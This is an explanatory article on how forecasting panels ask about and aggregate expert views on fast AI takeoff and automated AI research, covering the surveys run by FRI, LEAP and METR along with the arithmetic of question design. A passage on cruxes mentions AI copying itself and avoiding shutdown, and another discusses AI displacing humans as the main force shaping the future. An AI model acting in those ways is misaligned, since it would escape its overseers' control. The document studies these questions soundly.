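# How expert panels forecast fast AI takeoff and automated AI research

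## What panels are asked to judge

A forecasting panel is a group of people who answer the same questions about the future under set rules. Since the mid-2010s, several organisations have put questions about advanced AI to AI researchers, economists and people with strong records in past forecasting contests. The most common question is when AI will reach a stated level of ability. That level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people across most cognitive work, though the exact definition differs between surveys.

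Very different expectations can produce the same forecast date for AGI, so the date alone doesn't show what a forecaster expects. Suppose two forecasters, Ruth and Omar, both say at the end of 2026 that AGI will arrive at the end of 2033. Ruth thinks AGI is seven years of work away at the present pace, and she expects that pace to hold. Omar thinks it is fifteen years of work away at the present pace, but he expects AI systems to take over AI research at the end of 2031 and make it five times as fast. He therefore expects five years of work to be done by then and the other ten in the following two years. For 2034, Ruth expects one more year of ordinary progress, while Omar expects at least five years' worth and perhaps a fast takeoff, a passage from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI in months or a few years.

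Real experts divide in much the same way. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicts that AI progress will speed up in the coming years. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) brought experts together in July 2025 and found no consensus on whether acceleration or a plateau was more likely. The participants started from different assumptions about how AI research works. CSET concluded that new data might therefore fail to settle the dispute, and that an extreme acceleration might be hard to detect or rule out in advance. If that is right, a panel has to ask about experts' assumptions as well as their predicted dates.

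### How automated research could speed itself up

The idea of a fast AI takeoff goes back at least to the 1960s, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote the essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

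Good's argument starts from a machine that outdoes people at everything. The present claim needs much less: AI systems that are good at AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use Good's term for an AI-driven acceleration that squeezes years of advances into months or less. (R&D is research and development. The authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and also staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies whose work is in question.)

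The loop starts with research labour, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides into thinking up and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI can help with any of these or do all of them. Once a system can do an expert's share, a company can run as many copies as its computers allow. Chan, Winter and colleagues roughly estimate that number for OpenAI, whose computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) a day. AI models used about 500,000 tokens each on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or anywhere from 2 million to 200 million if the token count per task is off by a factor of ten. By comparison, frontier companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems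 will need about as much computing power to run as today's systems do, which may be wrong.

This workforce then improves AI software, including its algorithms, training data and code. The better systems join the workforce, making it larger or more skilled, so the next improvement comes sooner. Software matters most here because a company can put a new system to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips require factories that take years to build. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but people still did most of that work, and they did not get faster. As AI takes over more of the research, each improvement speeds up a larger part of the process that produces the next one.

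Several things work against this feedback loop. Easy discoveries run out, so the same rate of progress takes more and more effort. Extra researchers need computing power for their experiments, and the loop does not supply it. Training data may run short, some tasks may resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more, however skilled its designers are. An equation can model the opposing effects of faster research and harder problems, but the value of its key parameter is uncertain.

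Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, a single slow step limits how much faster a whole job can go. If AI did 90% of a job instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their old speed, the whole job would go only ten times faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a mild case at the company, where human review of code became a bottleneck once AI was writing so much of it.

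A panel therefore has to distinguish between automated AI research, an intelligence explosion and a fast takeoff. AI could do nearly all AI research without causing an intelligence explosion if rising difficulty cancelled the gains. A fast takeoff might result from an intelligence explosion, but it might also result from a sudden jump in computing power or a new research idea.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

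Omar's assumption has become easier to examine because AI companies now publish figures on how they use AI in their own research. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite two measures from Anthropic. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed on its own, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The 26% figure is much lower, but it is closer to what panels mean by automated research.

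Anthropic acknowledges that the amount of code produced is a poor measure of progress. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median guess was that AI let them produce about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

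The systems are strongest where someone else has set the goal. In one recurring test, Anthropic gives a model some code that trains a small AI system and tells it to make the code run faster. The average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The systems can also complete longer tasks than before. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. At a 50% success rate, the time horizon of Anthropic's models rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to twelve hours two years later.

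Anthropic has tested how well models choose what to work on. It collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate model, which could see how the session ended, rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's in 64% of cases. This doesn't show that the model has better judgement than a human, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher went wrong. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20% of the time.

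OpenAI's situation is similar. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

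These numbers come from the companies themselves and mostly measure activity. METR spent about eleven weeks studying whether AI itself is improving faster, with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. According to the METR posts in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), it saw no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would slow progress within twelve months. However, its view had shifted during the work, and it may have missed some bottlenecks.

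The 1.9 speedup might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* lists both among METR's caveats. METR also judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, fully on its own, to the most important parts of training a model. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

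The Indian Express reports that, in informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Yet on METR's central estimate, progress had increased by a factor of only 1.9. People may overrate their own gains, slower steps may hold up the extra output, or the newest model may have arrived too recently to affect the scores. Panellists who have read only one of these figures will start from different assumptions depending on which one it was.

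Ruth expected the pace to hold, so she has to explain the speed-up. But the speed-up doesn't prove Omar right, because over a single year a one-off lift from better tools would look much like the start of a compounding loop.

### The parts of a forecast

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as "There is a 30% chance that AI systems will do nearly all of some company's AI research by the end of 2030." Either outcome is consistent with a 30% chance, so showing that the estimate was bad requires the results of many forecasts, not just one.

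Forecasters use "median" in two ways. One person's median date for AGI is the date by which they give it an even chance of arriving, such as the end of 2033. A panel's median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. If five members say 5%, 10%, 20%, 60% and 90%, the median is 20%, and it would still be 20% if the two highest answers were 21% and 22%. Fast takeoff may be a minority view on a given panel, so readers interested in it also need to see the spread of answers.

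A resolution rule states in advance how the organisers will settle a question: "Yes, if METR publishes a 50% time horizon of one working month or more for any AI system by 31 December 2028; otherwise no." Without one, two people can agree on all the facts in 2028 and still disagree about whose forecast was right.

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming that another has occurred, such as "If AI systems do nearly all AI research by 2030, there is a 50% chance that progress will be five times faster within two years." Conditional forecasts can show how Ruth's view differs from Omar's, and can reveal disagreement between panellists who give the same overall probability. Suppose one panellist puts automated research at 80% and the chance that it would bring a fast takeoff at 25%. Another says 25% and 80%. Ignoring other routes, both arrive at 20% for a fast takeoff,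 but they disagree about how likely automated research is and what it would lead to. News that AI had taken over research at some company would raise the first panellist's estimate of a fast takeoff to 25% and the second's to 80%.

### Who collects the forecasts

AI Impacts, a research project, surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. It ran large surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023 and kept many of the questions the same, which lets readers compare answers over time.

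The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) studies how to improve forecasts on questions that matter for policy. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters (generalists with top records in past forecasting tournaments) and domain experts traded arguments and revised their estimates.

FRI also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it launched in 2025. FRI asks the same group of experts new questions about AI's progress and effects in each round, so it can track how their views change.

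METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) mainly measures what AI systems can do, and forecasters use its time horizons as evidence and to resolve forecasting questions. It has also gathered forecasts in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study of what might happen if automated research compressed many years of progress into months.

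## Writing a question about fast takeoff that can be settled

A good question about fast takeoff gets different answers from people with different expectations, such as Ruth and Omar, and lets someone judge later whose answer was better. Most wordings that meet one of these aims well meet the other less well. Organisers have asked panellists to endorse an argument; to forecast a measured rate of progress, the time between two milestones, or an indirect sign such as energy use; and to choose the scenario that fits best.

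### Endorsing an argument

The easiest way to write a question is to present the case for an intelligence explosion and ask people whether they believe it. AI Impacts has done this since 2016. In the survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers read an argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress will speed up, including progress in AI. The argument added that in under five years this loop "could" make technological progress more than ten times as fast. Researchers rated how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct". The median answer was in the 41–60% band in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

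Respondents don't need technical definitions for this. The argument is also conditional, so someone can accept it and still think that automated research is a century away.

But no event will settle the question, and the word "could" makes the answers hard to interpret. A researcher who thinks a tenfold speed-up is possible but unlikely might still call the argument 90% likely to be correct. The 41–60% is therefore not a probability that an intelligence explosion will happen. In the same survey, the median researcher gave only a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

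### Measuring the rate of progress

METR and FRI wanted to ask about an event that someone could in principle observe. In their pilot study, they asked for the probability that, before 2029, there would be a two-year period in which effective compute grew by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Growth that fast would be at least three times the earlier rate.

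Effective compute combines computing power and better algorithms in one number. To compare an old model with a new one, METR asks how many times the old model's computing power developers would have needed to match the new model with the old algorithms, if they had about three months to adapt to the larger scale. If the new model used twice as much computing power and its algorithms needed half as much for the same result, effective compute grew fourfold.

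Growth of this kind compounds, so a threefold acceleration is bigger than it sounds. Suppose effective compute grew tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, which is a millionfold rise over six years. The event requires the same rise in two years, which means growing a thousandfold a year, or tenfold every four months. A hurried panellist might take "three times as fast" to mean thirtyfold a year, but that gives only a 900-fold rise in two years, less than a thousandth of what the question requires.

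The required growth also depends heavily on the past rate. If effective compute grew by a factor of *g* a year, it must grow by an average factor of *g*³ a year for the event to occur. That is 125-fold a year if the past rate was fivefold, and 27,000-fold if it was thirtyfold. Panellists can picture the event only if they know which past rate to use.

The deadline is also a problem, because a two-year period that ends before 2029 must begin by 1 January 2027. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold in 2027, as before, and then AI systems take over AI research on 1 January 2028 and triple the pace. Effective compute then grows a thousandfold in 2028 and ten-thousandfold over the two years. That is a hundredth of the required rise, so the answer is "no", although a takeoff may be under way. For a "yes", effective compute would have to grow 100,000-fold in 2028, which is five times the old pace.

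Omar expects AI systems to take over research at the end of 2031, so he should give this question nearly as low a probability as Ruth does. The pilot's median answers, 20% from experts and 8% from superforecasters, therefore mix beliefs about how likely an acceleration is at all with beliefs about how likely it is to start so soon. Asking about a two-year period that *begins* before 2029 would help a little. Asking the same question for 2029, 2033 and 2040 would help more, because Omar's answers would rise with the later dates while Ruth's stayed low.

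Settling the question also requires measuring effective compute, but nobody can run a 2018 algorithm with a million times the computing power to see how it would have done. Researchers have often compared models by how well they predict text, but this misses improvements made after the main training run, such as those behind reasoning models. METR and FRI instead imagined a panel of experts who would use benchmarks and other tests to judge the models' relative economic value, though a real panel might well disagree.

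Participants also had trouble with the definition, and METR found signs in their written reasons that some had understood the terms differently. This is a common problem. In a report on a later survey about AI use, METR (2026) calls respondents' difficulty with complex quantitative questions the most serious weakness of surveys.

Summaries of the result shorten the question's wording. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the pilot's event as six years of advancement compressed into two, which leaves out effective compute. METR's own introduction describes it as getting the past three years of AI improvements, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5, every year. That baseline is roughly 2022 to 2025, while the question uses 2018 to 2024. If progress was faster in the later period, the introduction sets a higher bar than the question panellists answered.

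A threshold in Anthropic's safety policy had a similar problem. It described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean that AI capabilities would improve twice as fast, or that researchers would be twice as productive. Anthropic changed the text in April 2026 to specify that it meant capabilities. The difference matters because twice the research effort need not produce twice the progress.

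Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 2026, gives an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, so doubling the rate means 81-fold growth. The new rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the increase. The pilot's main question has no such condition about the cause, so a huge rise in spending on chips could produce a "yes" without any automated research. Adding the condition brings the question closer to what people want to know, but someone then has to judge what is "plausible".

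A measured rate also has a margin of error. If a question asked whether progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, the answer would be "no" based on METR's central estimate of 1.9, but the confidence interval includes values both above and below 2. The question writer has to specify in advance whether the central estimate or the interval decides the answer.

### Timing the gap between two milestones

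A fast takeoff is by definition a quick rise from one level of AI ability to another, so forecasters can be asked how long the rise will take. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of AI's near future, estimates the time from a superhuman coder to wildly superhuman AI. Its forecasters set milestones in between and first estimate how long people would need to get from each stage to the next without AI's help. They expect AI systems to automate much of the research needed along the way.

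The distance can be measured in units other than years. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), two earlier models used the gap in effective compute between automating 20% of AI research and development tasks and automating all of them. A panel could forecast that gap separately from how fast AI developers would cross it.

This form of question avoids the deadline problem. A two-year gap between the milestones counts the same whether it begins in 2028 or 2048, so Omar can express his view without agreeing with anyone about dates. But the organisers may wait decades for the starting milestone, and if it never comes, they can't score the forecasts.

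The choice of starting milestone can also make a takeoff look fast. Suppose AI matches the best human researchers in 2029 and becomes far superhuman at research in 2033, but doesn't match human plumbers until 2032. The same history gives a takeoff of one year if the clock starts when AI can do *every* human task, and four years if it starts when AI can do research. A question about automated research should use research ability for both the starting and ending milestones.

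Published measurements can supply both milestones. Between 2024 and 2026, METR's 50% time horizon for Anthropic's models doubled roughly every 3.2 months. At that pace, going from one working month to one working year (a factor of twelve) would take about eleven and a half months. A question writer could ask: "If METR measures a 50% time horizon of at least one working month for some AI system, what is the probability that a system released within four months of it will reach one working year?" A "yes" would mean progress at about three times the earlier pace. But four months is short compared with the time between major releases, so a single well-timed release could decide the answer. Milestones further apart would be less sensitive to release timing, though METR would need even longer tasks to test them.

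### Watching for indirect signs

Energy use, economic growth and hiring are easier to look up than effective compute. METR and FRI asked about global energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, and about disasters on the scale of COVID-19. They chose events that would be hard to miss if AI transformed or destabilised the world.

In the fourth round of LEAP, in November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked less dramatic questions to get forecasts bearing on AI that improves AI. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports questions about a hard coding benchmark, the share of new hires at large technology companies who have little experience, the value of AI companies per employee, and the capacity of very large data centres.

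Organisers can settle most of these from published figures, but the signs may not track takeoff. Software could improve very fast on existing chips and barely change world energy use. The value of AI companies per employee could double in a stock-market bubble, and some LEAP panellists did attribute high valuations to a bubble.

Panellists who disagree about how likely a fast takeoff is can therefore give the same low forecast for an indirect sign of one. Suppose one panellist gives a takeoff a 40% chance, but thinks it would have only a 5% chance of doubling energy use within a year. Another gives a takeoff a 2% chance and is certain that it would double energy use in that time. If nothing else could double it, both forecast a 2% chance of doubling. The organisers can tell them apart only by also asking how likely the sign would be if a takeoff happened. Questions about economic growth have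 the same problem, and growth also lags because businesses take time to adopt what AI can do.

A sign can also stop being useful before the deadline. The median LEAP expert expected the best score on the coding benchmark to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of its problems. According to a comment under FRI's post, that meant solving five of fifteen problems. With so few problems, a handful of solutions can match five years of expected progress, and readers can then learn little about automated research from the remaining years of the forecast.

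### Choosing the best-fitting scenario

Scenarios let a panel judge the whole state of AI instead of one number. In LEAP's first round, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but it rarely solves difficult problems in a new way.
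- In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days, and laboratories use it to make rapid but incremental advances.
- In the rapid scenario, no freelance software engineer can outperform AI, and AI researchers can finish years of research in days, weeks or months.

The scenarios also cover novels, music, self-driving cars and household robots. An ability counts if some AI system can do the work reliably and for no more than a human professional would cost, even if nobody has put it to use.

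Few people could agree from a single statistic which of these scenarios had arrived, so in December 2030 FRI plans to survey LEAP's members, or a similar group, on which one best matches AI's abilities. In 2025, FRI asked panellists to forecast what *percentage of LEAP panellists* would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid".

The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. However, the white paper published on 10 November 2025 reported that the average expert saw a 23% *chance* of a world closest to the rapid scenario. It also reported the 28% for "slow" as a chance.

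Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, criticised the question within days. Bouchard complained that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, so panellists had no option for stagnation. Such a high lowest option might also raise their expectations, and measuring that effect would require a second version of the question. Bouchard also complained that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate who is forecast to win 55% of the vote might have a 90% chance of winning.

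Bouchard credits another forum writer, titotal, with persuading FRI that this was an error and with explaining it in full. A panellist could be asked for the chance that progress will be rapid, the chance that "rapid" will get the most votes, or the share of votes that "rapid" will get. These questions sound alike, and FRI asked for the share but reported the answers as the chance of rapid progress.

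Suppose a panellist, Elena, gives rapid progress a 30% chance. If it happens, she expects 95% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose "rapid" anyway, because they will be impressed by what AI can do. The average share she should expect is:

0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 15% = 28.5% + 10.5% = 39%

FRI scores single-number estimates by squared error, so a forecaster does best by giving this average. Elena's best answer is therefore 39%, although she gives rapid progress only a 30% chance. If FRI used absolute error instead, her best answer would be 15%, the median of her forecast, because she thinks that result is more likely than not. A colleague who was certain that progress would *not* be rapid, but expected 39% of the panel to say it was, would also answer 39%. Readers therefore can't infer a forecaster's belief about rapid progress from the answer without knowing how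 the forecaster expects the panel to respond.

A forecaster's best answer matches their probability for the event when everyone expects the vote to be unanimous and correct. Bouchard gives the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that an Icelandic volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them will agree, so the result will be close to 0% or 100%. Under squared error, someone who thinks an eruption 51% likely should answer 51%, though Bouchard argued for 100%. FRI's original reading would have worked for this question, but it fails for AI progress because the panel is likely to split.

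By 2 December 2025, FRI had corrected the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will say the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The correction can't show how each panellist understood the question. Some may have given their own probability of rapid progress, while others may have tried to predict the vote.

Connacher Murphy, the white paper's first author, had replied to Bouchard before the correction, without claiming to speak for FRI. He said the question was not built to capture extreme possibilities, meaning progress slower than the slow scenario or faster than the rapid one. He argued that a panellist who expected stagnation could still choose "slow" as the best match, that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and that other LEAP questions covered a wider range. He also defended forecasting a later vote,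 because it lets FRI score and reward the forecasts.

These are fair reasons to include the question in a large survey, but they also mean that its result can't support a claim about fast takeoff. Even if the 23% were a probability, it would not be the probability of a takeoff, because the "rapid" option includes both a world that barely meets its description and one in which AI is far beyond human ability. People also disagree about where the scale starts. Bouchard thought the slow scenario described something close to AGI, while Murphy reported that some people believed that scenario had already arrived.

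FRI could have kept its scoring method and still learned what panellists believed by asking two questions: "What is the probability that the rapid scenario will best describe AI at the end of 2030?" and "What is the probability that more than half of the panel will choose it?" Answers to the first question would give readers the number that many of them thought they were getting, though the panel's vote would settle only the second.

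### A checklist for the question writer

- Write out the dates. State whether a period must begin or end before the deadline, and include a deadline late enough for someone who expects a takeoff in the 2030s.
- Put the arithmetic beside any phrase like "three times as fast": the past growth rate, the rate required and how long it must last.
- Name the data or the people who will settle the question. Decide now what happens if the data series stops or the margin of error includes both answers.
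- State whether the cause matters. If a surge in spending on chips shouldn't count as automated research, exclude it.
- Give people an option for less progress than the lowest scenario and one for more than the highest.
- Ask for a probability when you want a probability. If you also need a forecast of other people's votes, ask for it separately and explain the scoring.
- Have a few people answer a draft and explain in their own words what they thought it meant. Murphy and colleagues had to drop a LEAP question about AI in classrooms from their analysis because forecasters had read it in opposite ways.
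- Publish the result in the words of the question, including in the summary.

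## Choosing forecasters and combining their answers

The number of Ruths and Omars on a panel can decide its answer before anyone has read the question. Organisers usually mix several professions. FRI's LEAP panel, for example, includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. (Good Judgment is a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts.)

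### What each group knows

AI researchers know from experience how training runs fail and which problems have resisted years of work. That helps them judge whether research will get harder fast enough to cancel the gains from automating it. But few of them have a forecasting record, so organisers can't tell which ones forecast carefully. Their expertise may also be too narrow, since a specialist in computer vision may know little about automated coding. And a researcher who has spent years stuck on one problem may come to expect that AI systems will get stuck on it too.

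AI company staff have the best evidence on automated research, because they use systems that nobody outside has seen, but they often can't share it with the rest of the panel. Many also have a financial stake in their employer, or joined it because they expected AI to matter a great deal, so a panel full of them will probably lean towards fast takeoff.

Economists study how earlier technologies changed output, and they look for the slow step that delays the rest. An economist who reasons from the slow spread of electricity or computers will tend to doubt fast takeoff. That judgment could be right about the wider economy but wrong about AI research, where companies adopt new systems much faster.

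The evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from near-term questions. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* explains that the project, which won a forecasting contest run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, gave the name to the top 2% of its volunteers each year. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters could tell what would happen from what wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Superforecasters typically start from how often similar things have happened and adjust from there. AI systems have never taken over AI research, so superforecasters' forecasts of it depend heavily on what they count as similar.

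Enthusiasts on public forecasting sites such as Metaculus, which anyone can join, do well as a crowd. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, though the researchers found systematic bias in some very important areas. Enthusiasts also choose their own topics. In summer 2022, Metaculus users gave a global catastrophe a 30% chance, while superforecasters in FRI's tournament gave 9% on a very similar question. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that covers forecasting, suggests Metaculus is especially popular with people who already worry about such risks.

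### Who accepts and who stays

A panel's makeup depends on who accepts the invitation as well as on whom the organisers invite. In FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, analysts classed applicants as experts based on their publications and work history. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a fraction of the participants. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI risk is common in that movement, so the gap between the two groups' forecasts may partly reflect their social circles.

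Dropouts also change the makeup of a panel. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says that 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out. The commenter argues that superforecasters are used to tournaments, whereas an expert who agrees to spend months debating existential risks with strangers is probably unusually open to strange ideas. Such experts might also find a fast takeoff easier to believe in. To test the idea, the commenter proposes inviting academics from unrelated fields as a comparison group.

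Refusals could also tilt a panel the other way, because researchers who expect a takeoff within three years may be too busy to take part. Organisers can check for this by asking everyone they invite, including those who decline, one short question about takeoff. They should also publish how many people in each group accepted and how many finished.

### Four months of argument

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters, about half of them superforecasters and half experts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They answered 59 questions over four stages. Everyone first forecast alone. They then joined online groups made up of only superforecasters or only experts, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Later, the superforecasters and experts traded arguments with each other and revised their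 forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

FRI couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so it offered money for arguments that persuaded other participants, accurate forecasts of nearer events, and accurate guesses about what others would forecast.

The experts and superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts. The median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and about 0.4%. Disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains little of the gap. When FRI later asked the superforecasters to suppose AGI would arrive by 2070, their median for AI-caused extinction rose only from 0.38% to 1%.

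Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when a wrong forecast was unlikely to embarrass them. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Those participants also overestimated how worried the others were.

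Participants complained about the format. In a comment under FRI's announcement, one recalls waiting more than a week for replies from teammates who were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another doubts that written comment threads could handle such complex subjects. McCluskey would have preferred to drop most of the 59 questions and concentrate on a few, including how suddenly AGI would go from human to superhuman levels. Astral Codex Ten points out that the tournament had no question about whether or when superintelligence would arrive. The camps therefore argued about AI risk for four months without forecasting the speed of takeoff. Their accuracy on early questions has since shown little relation to their long-run views.

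### Finding out where the camps part

The Forecasting Research Institute's next project addressed some of these complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts discussed a single topic over eight weeks in April and May 2023, including on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

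FRI had picked people because they disagreed, so we can't tell from their forecasts how common either view is. They forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, by 2100. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six members who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the attention AI risk had received since the release of GPT-4.

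Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of their disagreement. FRI also looked for "cruxes", events before 2030 that would change people's minds. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Participants expected the answer to narrow a typical gap between the sides from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

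The sides agreed much more about the arrival of powerful AI than about what would follow. Each group's median forecast was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But when FRI asked for the year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics tended to assume the world changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

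The 405-year difference doesn't measure takeoff speed alone. A commenter asked whether the question included futures in which people willingly defer to AI advisers that serve their interests. A skeptic might expect superhuman AI by 2060 and still think people will stay in charge for centuries. A takeoff panel should therefore be asked about AI's abilities and its power separately.

### Paying people to predict one another

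The tournament used reciprocal scoring to pay people for predicting others' forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong records into two independent teams. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and receives a larger prize for a closer guess. Organisers can pay the prizes within days, even for a question about 2100.

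The paper uses an example to explain why people would bother to find the truth. Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if all three give the same number. A lazy guess is zero, a quick web search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million. They could all win by saying zero, but if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the modelling, and that anyone who does it will reach 500 million, their best move is to do it too. In an experiment on questions with known outcomes, forecasters using reciprocal scoring were as accurate as forecasters scored on the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than people with neither incentive.

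The method depends on careful people expecting one another to reach the same answer, and after the tournament, nobody should expect that on AI. Suppose Omar gives an event a 40% chance but expects the other team's median to be 5%. If his prize shrinks with the squared distance between his answer and that median, he can expect to win the most by answering 5%. If everyone who shares his view does the same, the panel will appear to agree far more than it does.

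Karger and colleagues recognise that forecasters may hide what they believe if they expect others to be biased or uninformed. They propose large teams so that information one forecaster keeps private is likely to be found by someone else. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But a team of outsiders won't find an AI company's confidential results, however large the team is. And if one forecaster differs from the others in how he weighs facts that everyone has read, there is no missing information for the team to find.

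A panel can keep Omar's 40% by asking him for both his own forecast and his prediction of the others' forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call pairing every long-run question about the world with a question about others' forecasts "shadowing". Organisers should be wary, though, of giving more weight to people who predict others well, because in the tournament those people gave lower estimates of every risk. They may have had better judgement, or they may have held views near the middle of the group, which would make the group easier for them to predict.

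### Five answers and three ways to pool them

Suppose five forecasters put the probability of a fast takeoff by 2040 at 1%, 2%, 8%, 40% and 70%. The median is 8% and the mean is 24.2%.

A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The five odds are about 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.0870, 0.667 and 2.33. Their product is 0.0000279, and the fifth root of that is 0.123. Converted back into a probability, this is 0.123 ÷ 1.123, or about 10.9%.

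Small changes to the panel show how differently the methods behave:

| Forecasts | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 8%, 40%, 70% | 8% | 24.2% | 10.9% |
| Lowest says 0.01% instead | 8% | 24.0% | 4.7% |
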